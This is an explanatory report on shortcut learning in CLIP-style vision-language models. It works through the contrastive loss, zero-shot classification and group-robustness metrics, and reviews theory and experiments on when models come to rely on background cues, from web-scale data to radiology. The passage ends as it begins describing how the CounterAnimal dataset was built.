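# Shortcut learning in CLIP-style vision-language models, general-purpose and domain-specialised

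## How CLIP-style models work and what counts as a shortcut

A CLIP-style model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained together so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. The name comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Such a model can sort images into classes it was given no labelled examples of, because each class needs only a written description. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) lists image search, content moderation, recommendation and text-to-image generation among the uses of these models.

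In photographs, polar bears mostly appear on snow and cows on grass, so a model trained on such pictures can learn to recognise the animal partly, or even mainly, by its background. A model's accuracy, its reliance on backgrounds, and whether that reliance harms a particular use are separate matters. A very accurate model can rely heavily on backgrounds, and this may do no harm where backgrounds never change.

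### Two encoders and one loss

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the original design, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The image encoder is either a convolutional network or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into patches. The text encoder is a Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, or list of numbers. A linear projection maps each vector into a shared space, where it is then rescaled to length one.

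Let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ the vector of caption $j$. If both vectors have length one, their dot product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In practice, image-text similarities fall in a much narrower range. *CLIPScore* (2021), which uses the similarity to score image captions, reports no negative values, and *Faster Diffusion* (2023) quotes a range of roughly zero to 0.4.

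During training the model receives a batch of $N$ true pairs, which gives $N^2$ possible combinations of image and caption, only $N$ of them correct. The softmax contrastive loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]
$$

The left-hand term is small when image $i$ is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The right-hand term is small when caption $i$ is closer to its own image than to the other images. The logit scale $s$ (the inverse of the temperature) multiplies the similarities before the exponential. Training adjusts it along with the other weights; Radford and colleagues started it at about 14 and capped it at 100 to keep training stable. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so each batch amounts to a classification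 problem with 32,768 classes and one example per class. The formula does not distinguish whether an image and caption are similar because of the animal or because of the ground beneath it.

Some newer CLIP-style models use a different loss. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) introduced SigLIP, which classifies each of the $N^2$ combinations separately as a true pair or a mismatch. A combination gets the score $t\,u_i\cdot v_j+b$, where the scale $t$ and offset $b$ are learned, and contributes $\log(1+e^{-z(t\,u_i\cdot v_j+b)})$ to the loss, where $z$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatch. The offset starts at −10 because mismatches far outnumber true pairs and would otherwise dominate the early training steps. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) points out that this loss yields a separate probability for each pair, not a distribution over classes.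 However, *BiCLIP* (2026) reports that people who use SigLIP as a classifier typically apply a softmax across the classes, so what follows holds for both kinds of model.

### Zero-shot classification

Zero-shot classification reuses the matching ability without any training on the new task. The user writes one text prompt per class and the text encoder converts each into a vector $v_c$. For an image with vector $u$, the probability of class $c$ is

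$$
P(c\mid u)=\frac{e^{s\,u\cdot v_c}}{\sum_{k}e^{s\,u\cdot v_k}}
$$

and the prediction is the class with the highest value. Radford and colleagues note that the text encoder is in effect writing the weights of a linear classifier, so adding a class means adding a sentence.

The wording of the sentence matters because web captions are rarely one word long and a bare label can be ambiguous. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete. Radford and colleagues therefore used "A photo of a {label}." as a default, with variants such as "a satellite photo of a {label}." for satellite images, and often averaged the vectors of many prompts for the same class.

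The example below uses a photograph of a polar bear standing on grass, three prompts of the default form, and a logit scale of 100. The similarities are invented but realistic. The right-hand columns give the values for the same bear on snow.

| Class in the prompt | Similarity, grass | Probability, grass | Similarity, snow | Probability, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| polar bear | 0.26 | 0.118 | 0.31 | 0.982 |
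| brown bear | 0.28 | 0.876 | 0.27 | 0.018 |
| sheep | 0.23 | 0.006 | 0.20 | 0.000 |

For the grass picture, the scaled similarities are 26, 28 and 23. Subtracting the largest gives −2, 0 and −5, whose exponentials are 0.135, 1 and 0.007. Dividing each by their sum, 1.142, gives the probabilities in the table. The model gives "brown bear" a high probability even though its similarity is only 0.02 above the second-highest, because the logit scale of 100 turns that gap into a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, in the odds. With a logit scale of 1, the three probabilities would all be close to a third.

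The model divides these probabilities among only the prompts it is given. If the user removes "brown bear" from the list, the model classifies the same photograph as a polar bear with 95% probability, even though the photograph's vector has not changed. How much a background harms accuracy therefore depends partly on which other classes the user has listed, so error rates from tests with different class lists are not directly comparable.

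### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

*Scene context* means everything in the image other than the labelled object, including the background, co-occurring objects and setting. In the bear pictures, it is the grass or snow.

In statistics, a *spurious correlation* is a non-causal one, produced by coincidence or a third factor. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the term that strictly. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed 287 papers and found a causal framing in only 12. Researchers objected to a correlation because it would not carry over to new data in 126 papers, because it was irrelevant to the task in 104, because it was harmful in 80, and because a person would not use it in 53 (a paper could count more than once). Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious rarely depends on the data alone, because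 it also depends on what the developer wanted the model to do.

This report uses the term more narrowly, for a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Whether a link fits this definition depends on the label. In Bell and Wang's example, a photograph labelled "tench", a freshwater fish, shows an angler holding his catch. The man is context for that label, but he would be part of what a caption about a fishing trip describes. This ambiguity especially affects CLIP-style models because their training captions often describe whole scenes. The ice in "a polar bear crossing the ice" is a legitimate thing to match, and it becomes spurious only when someone uses the model to name species.

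*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, represents a spurious correlation as a pair of a class and an attribute, such as polar bear and snow. The same attribute can be paired with several classes. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that the correlation can be perfect. For example, if every polar bear in a training set stands on snow, the set has no picture that can be used to distinguish the two.

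The term *shortcut learning* comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which classifies decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on both and fails only when the test data differ systematically from the training data. The intended solution works in all three cases. In the paper's toy example, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of a picture, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule that uses only position correctly classifies every new picture made the same way, but fails once the shapes move.

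An ordinary held-out test set, drawn at random from the same collection as the training data, cannot expose a shortcut. Only a *distribution shift* (a difference between training and test data) that breaks the particular correlation behind the shortcut can expose it. Geirhos and colleagues call a spurious correlation in the data, such as the one between cows and grass in a set of photographs, a shortcut opportunity. A *shortcut* is a decision rule in a trained model that uses the spurious correlation and fails when the correlation breaks. Finding such a correlation in the data does not prove that a model relies on it.

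### When context helps, decides or overrides

A non-causal cue can still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The moon drives both and neither causes the other, yet a forecaster could predict the tide fairly well from the light. Human viewers also use scene context. Requiring a model to always ignore everything but the object would discard useful information.

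The bear example can show where the background stops helping. In the table, the scaled similarity for "polar bear" minus that for "brown bear" is +4 on snow and −2 on grass. We can suppose that the visible animal contributes +1 to this margin, snow +3 and grass −3. This split is a simplification, because a real encoder mixes its inputs and a background can change how the encoder represents the animal. But *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) also treats objects and backgrounds as separable signals whose mismatch is a matter of degree.

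*Context helps legitimately* when the object itself provides too little information. A bear half a mile away is a few pale pixels and contributes roughly 0, but the snow contributes +3 and the model answers correctly. A field biologist would reason the same way. The inference is sound as long as pale shapes on snow really are polar bears where the model will be used.

*Context decides the answer* when the object is in plain view but the model gets it right only because of the surroundings. For example, if evening light turns the fur yellow and the animal contributes −1, the total on snow is still +2 and the label is correct. On plain grey the label would be wrong, although a person could identify the animal without the snow. This is the easiest form of dependence to miss because the answer counts as correct when accuracy is measured.

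*Context outweighs the object* when the animal alone would have produced the right answer but the background makes the answer wrong. In the example of the bear on grass, the animal contributes +1 and the grass −3, so the model chooses the label "brown bear".

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) turns similar distinctions into a procedure. A model classifies three versions of each picture: the whole picture, its object pasted onto a random background, and the background alone. If the model is right on the whole picture and the background alone but wrong on the pasted object, the background is "required". If it is right only on the pasted object, the background "fools" the model. "Fools" corresponds closely to context that outweighs the object. "Required" covers both the distant bear and the yellowish one, because the procedure records only whether each answer is right,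 so someone still has to look at the picture and judge whether the object was legible.

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, instead count a spurious feature as harmful if it alone can make a model predict a class when no object of that class is in the image. If a zero-shot model is given an image of an empty snowfield and three animal prompts, its softmax must rank one of the animals first, so a fair test needs a "no animal" prompt or a minimum similarity below which the model gives no answer.

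### Worst-group accuracy and the easy-hard drop

Single pictures do not measure a model. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the data into groups, one for each combination of a label $y$ and an attribute $a$ such as the background. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst:

$$
\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{(y,a)}\ \text{accuracy}(y,a)
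$$

The *easy-hard drop* is a model's accuracy on objects in usual backgrounds minus its accuracy on the same classes in unusual ones. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built the CounterAnimal photo collection for this comparison in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. The following test set of 1,000 pictures is invented.

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
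| polar bear on snow (easy) | 450 | 432 | 96% |
| polar bear on grass (hard) | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| brown bear on grass (easy) | 450 | 423 | 94% |
| brown bear on snow (hard) | 50 | 35 | 70% |

Average accuracy is 920 out of 1,000, or 92%. Worst-group accuracy is 60%. Over both classes, accuracy falls from 95% on the easy pictures to 65% on the hard ones, a drop of 30 percentage points. The drop is 36 points for polar bears and 24 for brown bears.

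The average hides both figures because it weights each group by its size, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes. The hard groups make up a tenth of the pictures here, so the average would still be 85.5% if the model got every one of them wrong. An average can even rank models in the wrong order. A rival that gets 880 of the 900 easy pictures and 50 of the 100 hard ones right scores 93%, a point higher than the first model, but its accuracy is 48 points lower on the hard pictures than on the easy ones.

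Neither measure replaces the other. A model that gets 60% in all four groups has the same worst-group accuracy as the model in the table but no drop, because it struggles to recognise bears on any background. A large drop does not prove that the background caused the errors, since photographs taken on grass may also differ in season, distance or light. Accuracy estimates from small groups are also noisy. With 50 pictures, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and taking the minimum over many such groups tends to select one that scored low by chance.

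How much harm a shortcut does depends on the user's images. If a camera on the sea ice photographed only polar bears on snow, the model in the table would be 96% accurate, and its dependence on snow would do no harm. If the camera were moved to summer tundra, accuracy would fall to 60% with the same model and prompts.

### General-purpose and specialised models

A *general-purpose model* learns from broad web data. A *specialised model* is a CLIP-style model that developers have trained, or trained further, on image-text pairs from one domain, such as pathology slides, fashion photographs or satellite images. Developers who train from scratch, as Radford and colleagues did with CLIP itself, start with random weights, so whatever the model associates with a class comes from the data of that one run. Further training starts from a general-purpose *checkpoint*, a released set of trained weights,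 so the new model inherits the old one's links between objects and backgrounds. Further training may weaken these links, leave them unchanged, or add new ones from the domain, and it can also cause *forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities. Only a comparison with the parent checkpoint, on the same images and with the same prompts, can separate the context dependence that a further-trained model inherited from what it learned later.

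## Why contrastive training can reward background cues

CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, and most of the captions competing with an image's own come from pictures with a different background. If one web picture in a thousand shows snow, about 33 captions in a batch belong to snow pictures. Given a picture of a bear in snow, a model that can only distinguish snow pictures and their captions from the rest can rule out nearly all the wrong captions. Guessing evenly among the 33 snow captions instead of the whole batch lowers its loss on that picture from ln 32,768 (about 10.4) to ln 33 (about 3.5), even if it can't recognise a bear.

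Training can link "polar bear" to snow even if the captions don't mention snow. If the words "polar bear" appear mostly in captions of snowy pictures, the text encoder can lower the loss by placing their embeddings near those of snowy images. The prompt "A photo of a polar bear." then also lies near snowy images, so a snowy background raises an image's "polar bear" score in zero-shot classification.

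Recognising the animal also lowers the loss, so the model can use a background cue but does not have to depend on it. Two research groups have used nearly the same simplified model to calculate how much weight each cue receives, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

### A model with one animal feature and one background feature

Wang and colleagues reduce each image and its caption to two numbers. The invariant feature $z_{inv}$ stands for the animal and the spurious feature $z_{spu}$ for the background. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability (say, polar bear or brown bear). The background type $a$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The two features follow bell curves around these values:

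$$
z_{inv}\sim\mathcal{N}(y,\sigma_{inv}^2),\qquad z_{spu}\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu a,\sigma_{spu}^2)
$$

The spurious mean $\mu$ measures the strength of the background signal relative to the animal signal, which the theorem fixes at 1. In the training data $p$ is close to 1, but in the test data it is one half, so the background there carries no information about the animal.

A high $p$ is realistic for some animals. Wang and colleagues looked at the 100 images that best matched "ice bear" in LAION-5B, a public collection of web image-text pairs, and counted 17 with snow behind the animal and 1 with grass. They counted 23 with snow and 26 with grass for the Arctic fox.

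Both encoders are linear, meaning that each multiplies its input by a matrix ($W_I$ for images, $W_T$ for text). With $s_{ij}$ as the dot product of encoded image $i$ and encoded caption $j$, the loss over $n$ pairs is

$$
\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\big[(s_{ij}-s_{ii})+(s_{ji}-s_{ii})\big]+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert W_I^{\top}W_T\rVert_F^2
$$

The double sum falls as true pairs become more similar and mismatched pairs become less similar. The last term, with $\rho>0$, stops the weights from growing without limit. This linearised loss replaces the logarithms and exponentials of the real loss with linear terms, which makes the minimum easy to find. At the minimum, the weight linking an image feature to a caption feature is proportional to their covariance, which measures how much more they rise and fall together in true pairs than in mismatched ones.

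The prompt for class $y'$ represents the average caption of that class when backgrounds are random, so its background value is zero. An image's similarity to that prompt is then proportional to

$$
y'\left[(1+\sigma_{inv}^2)\,z_{inv}+c\,z_{spu}\right]
$$

where $c$ is the covariance between the background in the images and the animal in the captions. The background therefore affects the answer even though the prompt does not mention it. If backgrounds had been random during training, $c$ would be zero and the background would drop out.

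Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues turns this into an error bound. It assumes that the animal varies more than the background ($\sigma_{inv}>\sigma_{spu}$), that $p$ approaches 1 as the data grow, and that the inputs have at least on the order of $n$ dimensions. It also requires a strong background signal:

$$
\mu\ \geq\ \frac{\sigma_{inv}^2+2}{2}\ \geq\ 1
$$

With high probability, the trained model's error on test images where background and label conflict ($a\neq y$) is then at least $1-\Phi(\kappa_1)-o(1)$, and its accuracy where they agree is at least $1-\Phi(\kappa_2)-o(1)$, with

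$$
\kappa_1=\frac{\sigma_{inv}^2+2-2\mu p}{D},\qquad \kappa_2=\frac{-2\mu p-\sigma_{inv}^2}{D},\qquad D=\sqrt{(1+\sigma_{inv}^2)^2\sigma_{inv}^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_{spu}^2}
$$

Here $\Phi(\kappa)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $\kappa$, and $o(1)$ stands for terms that vanish as $n$ grows.

With $\mu=2$, $p=0.95$, $\sigma_{inv}=1$ and $\sigma_{spu}=0.5$, the strength condition holds, since 2 is more than 1.5. Then $2\mu p=3.8$ and $D=\sqrt{4+1.96}\approx2.44$, which gives $\kappa_1=-0.8/2.44\approx-0.33$ and $\kappa_2=-4.8/2.44\approx-1.97$. If we ignore the vanishing terms, the model's error is at least about 63% on pictures whose background conflicts with the label, which is worse than a coin toss, and its accuracy is at least about 97% when the background agrees with the label.

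The published proof mistakenly uses $2\mu p-1$ for the covariance $c$, where the definition of the two features implies $\mu(2p-1)$, and places the conflicting background at −1 instead of $-\mu$. The two versions agree when $\mu=1$ but differ for stronger backgrounds. Calculating from the definition gives an error of about 77% on conflicting pictures and an accuracy above 99% on agreeing ones. The conclusion therefore still holds, but the published bound understates the effect in this example.

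### What the linear setting leaves out

A linear encoder gives the background the same weight in every picture, whatever the choice of $W_I$. A real image encoder can in principle learn to rely on snow only when the animal is hard to see. Real scenes also have many object and background features, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

The linearised loss weights every mismatched pair equally throughout training. Under the real softmax loss, a mismatched caption that already scores far below the true one has almost no effect on the next training step, so the model learns mostly from captions it still easily confuses with the true one. For a polar bear on snow, those might be captions for other animals on snow, where only the animal distinguishes the right caption. The linearised loss therefore cannot show whether further training would correct a model that learned the background first.

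The theorem is also asymptotic, and it describes the minimum of the loss, not the path training takes towards it. It gives no size for the vanishing terms, so the 63% figure is not guaranteed for any model trained on a finite dataset. Most importantly, nobody has measured $\mu$ for real photographs. Theorem 1 establishes that contrastive training can favour the background when the background signal is strong enough, but it does not establish how often the signal is that strong.

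### Fine-tuning on coloured backgrounds

Wang and colleagues tested the prediction on real encoders with ColoredCOCO, a dataset they built from nine classes of everyday objects on coloured backgrounds. In the training set, 80% of the images in each class had the background colour assigned to that class, and the other 20% had colours drawn from ten others. In the shifted test set, each object appeared on the eight colours assigned to the other classes, so the background colour always matched a wrong class.

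They then trained two of OpenAI's CLIP checkpoints further in three ways. The first two methods used the contrastive loss, one with captions that named only the object and the other with captions that also named the background colour. The third was ordinary supervised training, with a new classifier on top of the image encoder.

| Checkpoint | Further training | Accuracy, usual colours | Accuracy, shifted colours |
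|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none (zero-shot) | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50 | contrastive, object named | 95.7% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50 | contrastive, object and colour named | 94.1% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50 | supervised | 94.4% | 5.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | none (zero-shot) | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | contrastive, object named | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | contrastive, object and colour named | 97.1% | 1.7% |
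| ViT-B/16 | supervised | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Five of the six further-trained models scored below 11% on the shifted colours, worse than random guessing among the nine classes, which means that they were following the colour. But all six scored at least 94% on the test with usual colours, where a rule based on colour alone would have scored little more than 80% if the test had the same mix as the training set. The models apparently recognised many of the objects when the colour was uninformative, but the colour overrode the object when the two conflicted.

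Naming the colour in the caption, as in "a photo of a dog in green background", did not help, even though it gave the model separate words to attach to the green. "Dog" and "green" still occurred together in the captions as often as dogs and green did in the images.

The checkpoints without further training lost less than two points, so the colour links came from that training rather than the original web data. ColoredCOCO is therefore fairly good evidence of what can happen when a developer adapts a general-purpose model to a small, skewed dataset, but weaker evidence about pretraining on hundreds of millions of varied captions. Wang and colleagues also chose each model's training settings by its accuracy on the usual colours, which can favour the runs that learned the colour links most thoroughly.

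Weak understanding of the captions was another possible explanation. To rule it out, Wang and colleagues trained models on coloured handwritten digits and replaced the text encoder with exact codes for the digit and the colour. These perfect captions gave the contrastive loss no clear advantage over supervised training. In one two-class version, the digit matched the training label 75% of the time and the colour 90%. When the colours were reversed at test time, the contrastive model scored 16.4% and the supervised one 17.1%. When the digit matched 90% of the time and the colour 75%, they scored 81.9% and 80.2%.

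### The case that contrastive training helps

In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion with the same linear encoders and loss, a setup that Wang and colleagues took from them. Two mechanisms produce the result.

The first comes from contrasting images within a class. Cows differ greatly in shape and colour, while grass is mostly plain green. A supervised classifier gets the same label for every cow, so it gains most from the feature that varies least, the grass. A contrastive model must also match each cow to its own caption and push it away from the captions of other cows. If the captions describe the individual animals, the model has to learn what cows look like to tell them apart. This effect corresponds to the $\sigma_{inv}^2$ in the animal's weight in the similarity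 formula above.

Xue and colleagues compare supervised and contrastive training when the correlation is nearly perfect and the background hardly varies. Drawing on earlier work, they show that a supervised model classifies at most a third of the conflicting pictures correctly. With $\sigma_{inv}=1$, the contrastive model classifies 69% of them correctly. Its accuracy over all test pictures is at least 81%, and no model could exceed 85%.

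The second mechanism lets one class correct the associations of another. Most pictures labelled as trees show green leaves, but a bare tree may stand behind a wolf. A supervised model has no use for that tree, because the label is "wolf". If the wolf's caption mentions it, a contrastive model can learn that trees and green leaves come apart. In the corresponding theorem there are $2m$ classes, the spurious feature is $\alpha$ times as strong as the core feature, and features of other classes appear at a fraction $\beta$ of full strength. For $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=1/3$, supervised accuracy on the test distribution is at most 60%, while the contrastive model reaches 100% provided that

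$$
\beta^2m>\frac{\alpha^2(1+\beta)}{1-\beta}-1+\beta^2
$$

With these values, the condition requires about 3,600 classes. A web-scale dataset covers that many, but a single-domain dataset may not.

Both mechanisms depend on what the captions contain. Xue and colleagues prove that the first weakens as captions describe less of the variation among the objects, and that describing variation in the background makes almost no difference. For the second, they derive a threshold for how often captions must mention each feature unrelated to the class. Accuracy is 100% above the threshold and at most 50% below it. With 10,000 classes and the values above, the threshold is 36%. The robustness advantage disappears if captions contain only class names.

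Experiments by Xue and colleagues support the role of captions. In one, the training images showed handwritten digits from 0 to 4 on a blue background and digits from 5 to 9 on a red one 99.5% of the time, with several shades of each colour. Contrastive training beat supervised training on randomly coloured test images only when the captions specified which variant of the digit appeared. Specifying the shade of the background had little effect. In another experiment, they trained small networks on top of frozen encoders with captions from MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, two sets of captioned photographs, and tested them on six shifted versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Contrastive models lost less accuracy than supervised ones under the shifts, and replacing the captions with class names reduced this advantage. However, the contrastive models were less accurate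 on ordinary images, so the two groups were about equally accurate on the shifted ones. The shifted versions also differ from ImageNet in much more than the background.

### Which assumptions make the results differ

The two theories differ mainly in how strong they assume the background is. Xue and colleagues set the spurious mean to 1, equal to the animal's, while Wang and colleagues require it to be larger. Caption content matters almost as much as background strength. The following values come from a direct calculation in the two-feature model, with $p=0.95$, $\sigma_{inv}=1$ and $\sigma_{spu}=0.5$ as before.

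| Spurious mean $\mu$ | What the captions convey about the animal | Error when background conflicts | Accuracy when background agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | class and individual appearance | 30% | 92% |
| 1 | class only | 46% | 96% |
| 2 | class and individual appearance | 77% | over 99% |
| 2 | class only | 97% | over 99% |

The model gets most conflicting pictures wrong once $\mu$ exceeds about 1.5 with detailed captions, or about 1.05 with captions that convey only the class. The last row resembles the ColoredCOCO results because both prompt styles in that experiment described every dog with the same word. The exact digit codes in the follow-up test did not describe individual digits either. Wang and colleagues therefore tested contrastive training without the detailed captions that Xue and colleagues consider essential, so their experiments do not refute Xue and colleagues' theory.

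Another difference between the theorems is that Xue and colleagues compare contrastive with supervised training, while Theorem 1 bounds the error of a contrastive model alone. A contrastive model can be more robust than a supervised one trained on similar data and still get most conflicting pictures wrong.

Evidence from trained models is similarly mixed. *From What to How* (2025) examined the internal components of several CLIP models and measured how well each model separated true images of a class from misleading ones. CLIP resisted spurious visual correlations better than linear classifiers did, but handled ambiguous class names and text within images much worse. However, part of the test used 50 artefacts already known from a particular dataset, and a classifier trained on that dataset would probably be more vulnerable to them than CLIP.

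### Language without a contrastive loss

CLIP-style training adds both language and the contrastive loss to supervised training. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) added only language in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*. They trained ordinary image classifiers on images and labels, with help from a frozen language model and without image-caption pairs.

Explicit guidance feeds a written description of each class to a language model and adds a term to the loss so that images of two classes become about as similar to each other as the descriptions are. Implicit guidance uses no text about the classes and passes the image features through a frozen block of the language model before they reach the classifier.

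On Waterbirds, which pairs land birds and water birds with land or water backgrounds, both methods improved accuracy in every group.

| Group | No guidance | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| land bird on land (easy) | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| land bird on water (hard) | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| water bird on water (easy) | 77.0% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| water bird on land (hard) | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

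At best, worst-group accuracy rose by almost 8 points, to 20%, but the drop in accuracy from easy to hard cases changed little. For land birds the drop shrank from about 55 points to 49 or 51, and for water birds it grew from 64 to 65 or 67. Much of the gain therefore came from recognising birds better in both easy and hard cases, and the models still depended heavily on the background.

The benefit was clearer on a version of CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, in which almost all women in the training data were blonde and almost all men were not. Accuracy on non-blonde women rose from 28% to 48% with explicit guidance and to 54% with implicit guidance, while accuracy on blonde women rose by less than 5 points. On small photographs with a different colour tint for each class, accuracy rose only from 16% to about 18%.

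Gowda and colleagues provide modest evidence that language can weaken a shortcut without a contrastive loss. Their results do not test CLIP's objective. They also do not involve the mechanism that Xue and colleagues describe, because every image of a class has the same description. The meaning of the descriptions cannot fully explain the results, because implicit guidance did about as well without any descriptions.

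### When several captions fit the same image

Another problem arises when a batch contains several captions that are equally true of an image. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (Gao, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for chest X-rays. A sentence such as "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs) is true of many patients, but the loss treats it as a wrong answer for all but one of them.

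Suppose that $m$ captions in the batch are true of an image. A model that recognises only medical facts gives all $m$ the same similarity, so the paired caption gets a probability of at most $1/m$ and the loss cannot fall below $\log m$. Gao and colleagues call this value the semantic floor. If half the captions in a batch of 128 are true of an image, the loss starts near log 128, or 4.85, and the floor is log 64, or 4.16. Recognising every fact correctly therefore lowers the loss by only 0.69. Any further reduction must come from details that distinguish the paired caption from 63 others that are equally true.

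The gradient shows what happens at the floor. Let $p$ be the model's current probabilities over the captions, and let $e$ be the target, which is 1 for the paired caption and 0 for the rest. Let $q$ be a fairer target that gives $1/m$ to each true caption. Each training step pushes the similarities in the direction

$$
e-p=(q-p)+(e-q)
$$

The first bracket shrinks to zero as the model learns which captions fit the image. The second depends only on the batch, so training doesn't shrink it. It raises the similarity of the paired caption and lowers that of the other captions that fit. Once the first bracket is zero, any feature that raises only the paired similarity lowers the loss at a rate of $1-1/m$, where $m$ is the number of captions in the batch that fit the image. The rate is zero when only one caption fits, one half when two fit, and 0.98 when 64 fit. With the fairer target, it would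 be zero for every $m$.

To distinguish one image-report pair from others, a feature must appear in some form in both the image and the report. It could be a marker at the border, a medical device or printed text in the image, and a habit of wording or sentence order in the report. For example, if one hospital uses a distinctive marker and its radiologists use a distinctive phrase, matching the marker to the phrase lowers the loss. This can work even when captions are nearly identical, but not when they are identical, because the text encoder then gives them the same vector.

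Gao and colleagues observed the predicted pattern on 60,000 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection with reports. They measured zero-shot performance as AUC, which is 50 for guessing and 100 for perfect ranking. When they trained on whole reports with batches of 128, AUC peaked at 66.1 and then fell to 60.1 while the training loss kept decreasing. When they trained on single sentences, which assert fewer things, AUC fell only from 68.2 to 66.5. The performance of a supervised classifier with the same image encoder did not decline late in training, which makes ordinary overfitting a less likely explanation.

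They also looked at where the model located an enlarged heart. The most strongly matching point was in the correct region 39% of the time at its peak, but only 21% by the end of training, when the heatmaps had drifted towards markers and devices. This is the study's most direct sign of a shortcut, though it covers only one finding.

To test the effect of the data's structure apart from the rest of radiology, Gao and colleagues built a synthetic dataset. Every image shows two cubes, a sphere and a cylinder, and short texts state their colours, sizes and materials. Performance again rose and then fell. Because the researchers knew every fact in every image, they could calculate the semantic floor before training. Performance peaked at about the point where the loss reached that floor. The overlap between captions is therefore enough to produce the decline without any medical content.

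Larger batches made the problem worse. If each unpaired caption has a 10% chance of being true of an image, the part of the gradient that teaches facts makes up about 7% of the gradient's initial energy (its squared length) in a batch of 128 and less than 1% in a batch of 1,024, according to a formula Gao and colleagues derive. On the X-rays, the model did not learn at all with batches of 1,024. General-purpose models usually benefit from large batches, which Gao and colleagues attribute to web captions rarely fitting more than one image.

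Gao and colleagues changed the training target so that every sentence true of an image counted as a correct answer, and kept the encoders and training data the same. With the same kind of labels as the test, AUC barely fell, from a peak of 81.6 to a final 81.4. With a different set of labels, it stayed at 75.8 from peak to finish, still well above the uncorrected model. The correction worked poorly on the reports' short summaries, where AUC still fell by about 7 points.

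### Why narrow, repetitive corpora are more exposed

The pressure to tell similar images apart helps in one theory and hurts in the other because the captions differ. In the model of Xue and colleagues, each caption describes its own cow, so the encoder learns about cows by distinguishing them. In the X-ray reports, many captions state the same facts, and the remaining differences have little to do with the patient's condition.

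Contrastive training on a corpus from one domain can easily reward background cues. Suppose a clothing catalogue has hundreds of entries close to "black cotton dress", written by several brands that each have their own studio and house style. A model can match images to captions by the studio backdrop and the brand's phrasing but not by the dress, so the loss rewards it for connecting backdrop to phrasing. A narrow corpus also has fewer classes, which weakens the second mechanism of Xue and colleagues because there are fewer examples, like the bare trees behind wolves, to break a false association. And if the captions give little beyond the class name, a weaker background cue is enough to dominate, as the calculation above illustrates.

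How much this applies to a specialised model depends on how often its captions overlap. A developer can estimate this by counting how many captions in a typical batch are true of each image. The direct evidence comes from radiology and a synthetic dataset. Gao and colleagues also started from an image encoder trained without captions, so their results concern what the contrastive loss adds in a narrow domain, not how those additions interact with the associations a general-purpose CLIP checkpoint has already learned.

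## Tests on real photographs sorted by background

In 2024 Wang and colleagues built the CounterAnimal collection to measure how much web-trained models depend on the backgrounds of ordinary photographs, a question the theories above leave open. They argue that most earlier robustness tests were variants of ImageNet designed to expose the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models. CLIP could do well on those tests and still have learned other shortcuts from web data.

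### How CounterAnimal was built

Wang and colleagues took animal names from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They manually removed photographs that were mislabelled or damaged, that showed several classes, or in which the animal was largely hidden or did not fill most of the frame. They then gave each remaining photograph one of 14 background labels, such as snow, grass, water, sky or "human" (a beetle on someone's hand, for instance), and discarded any that were hard to label.

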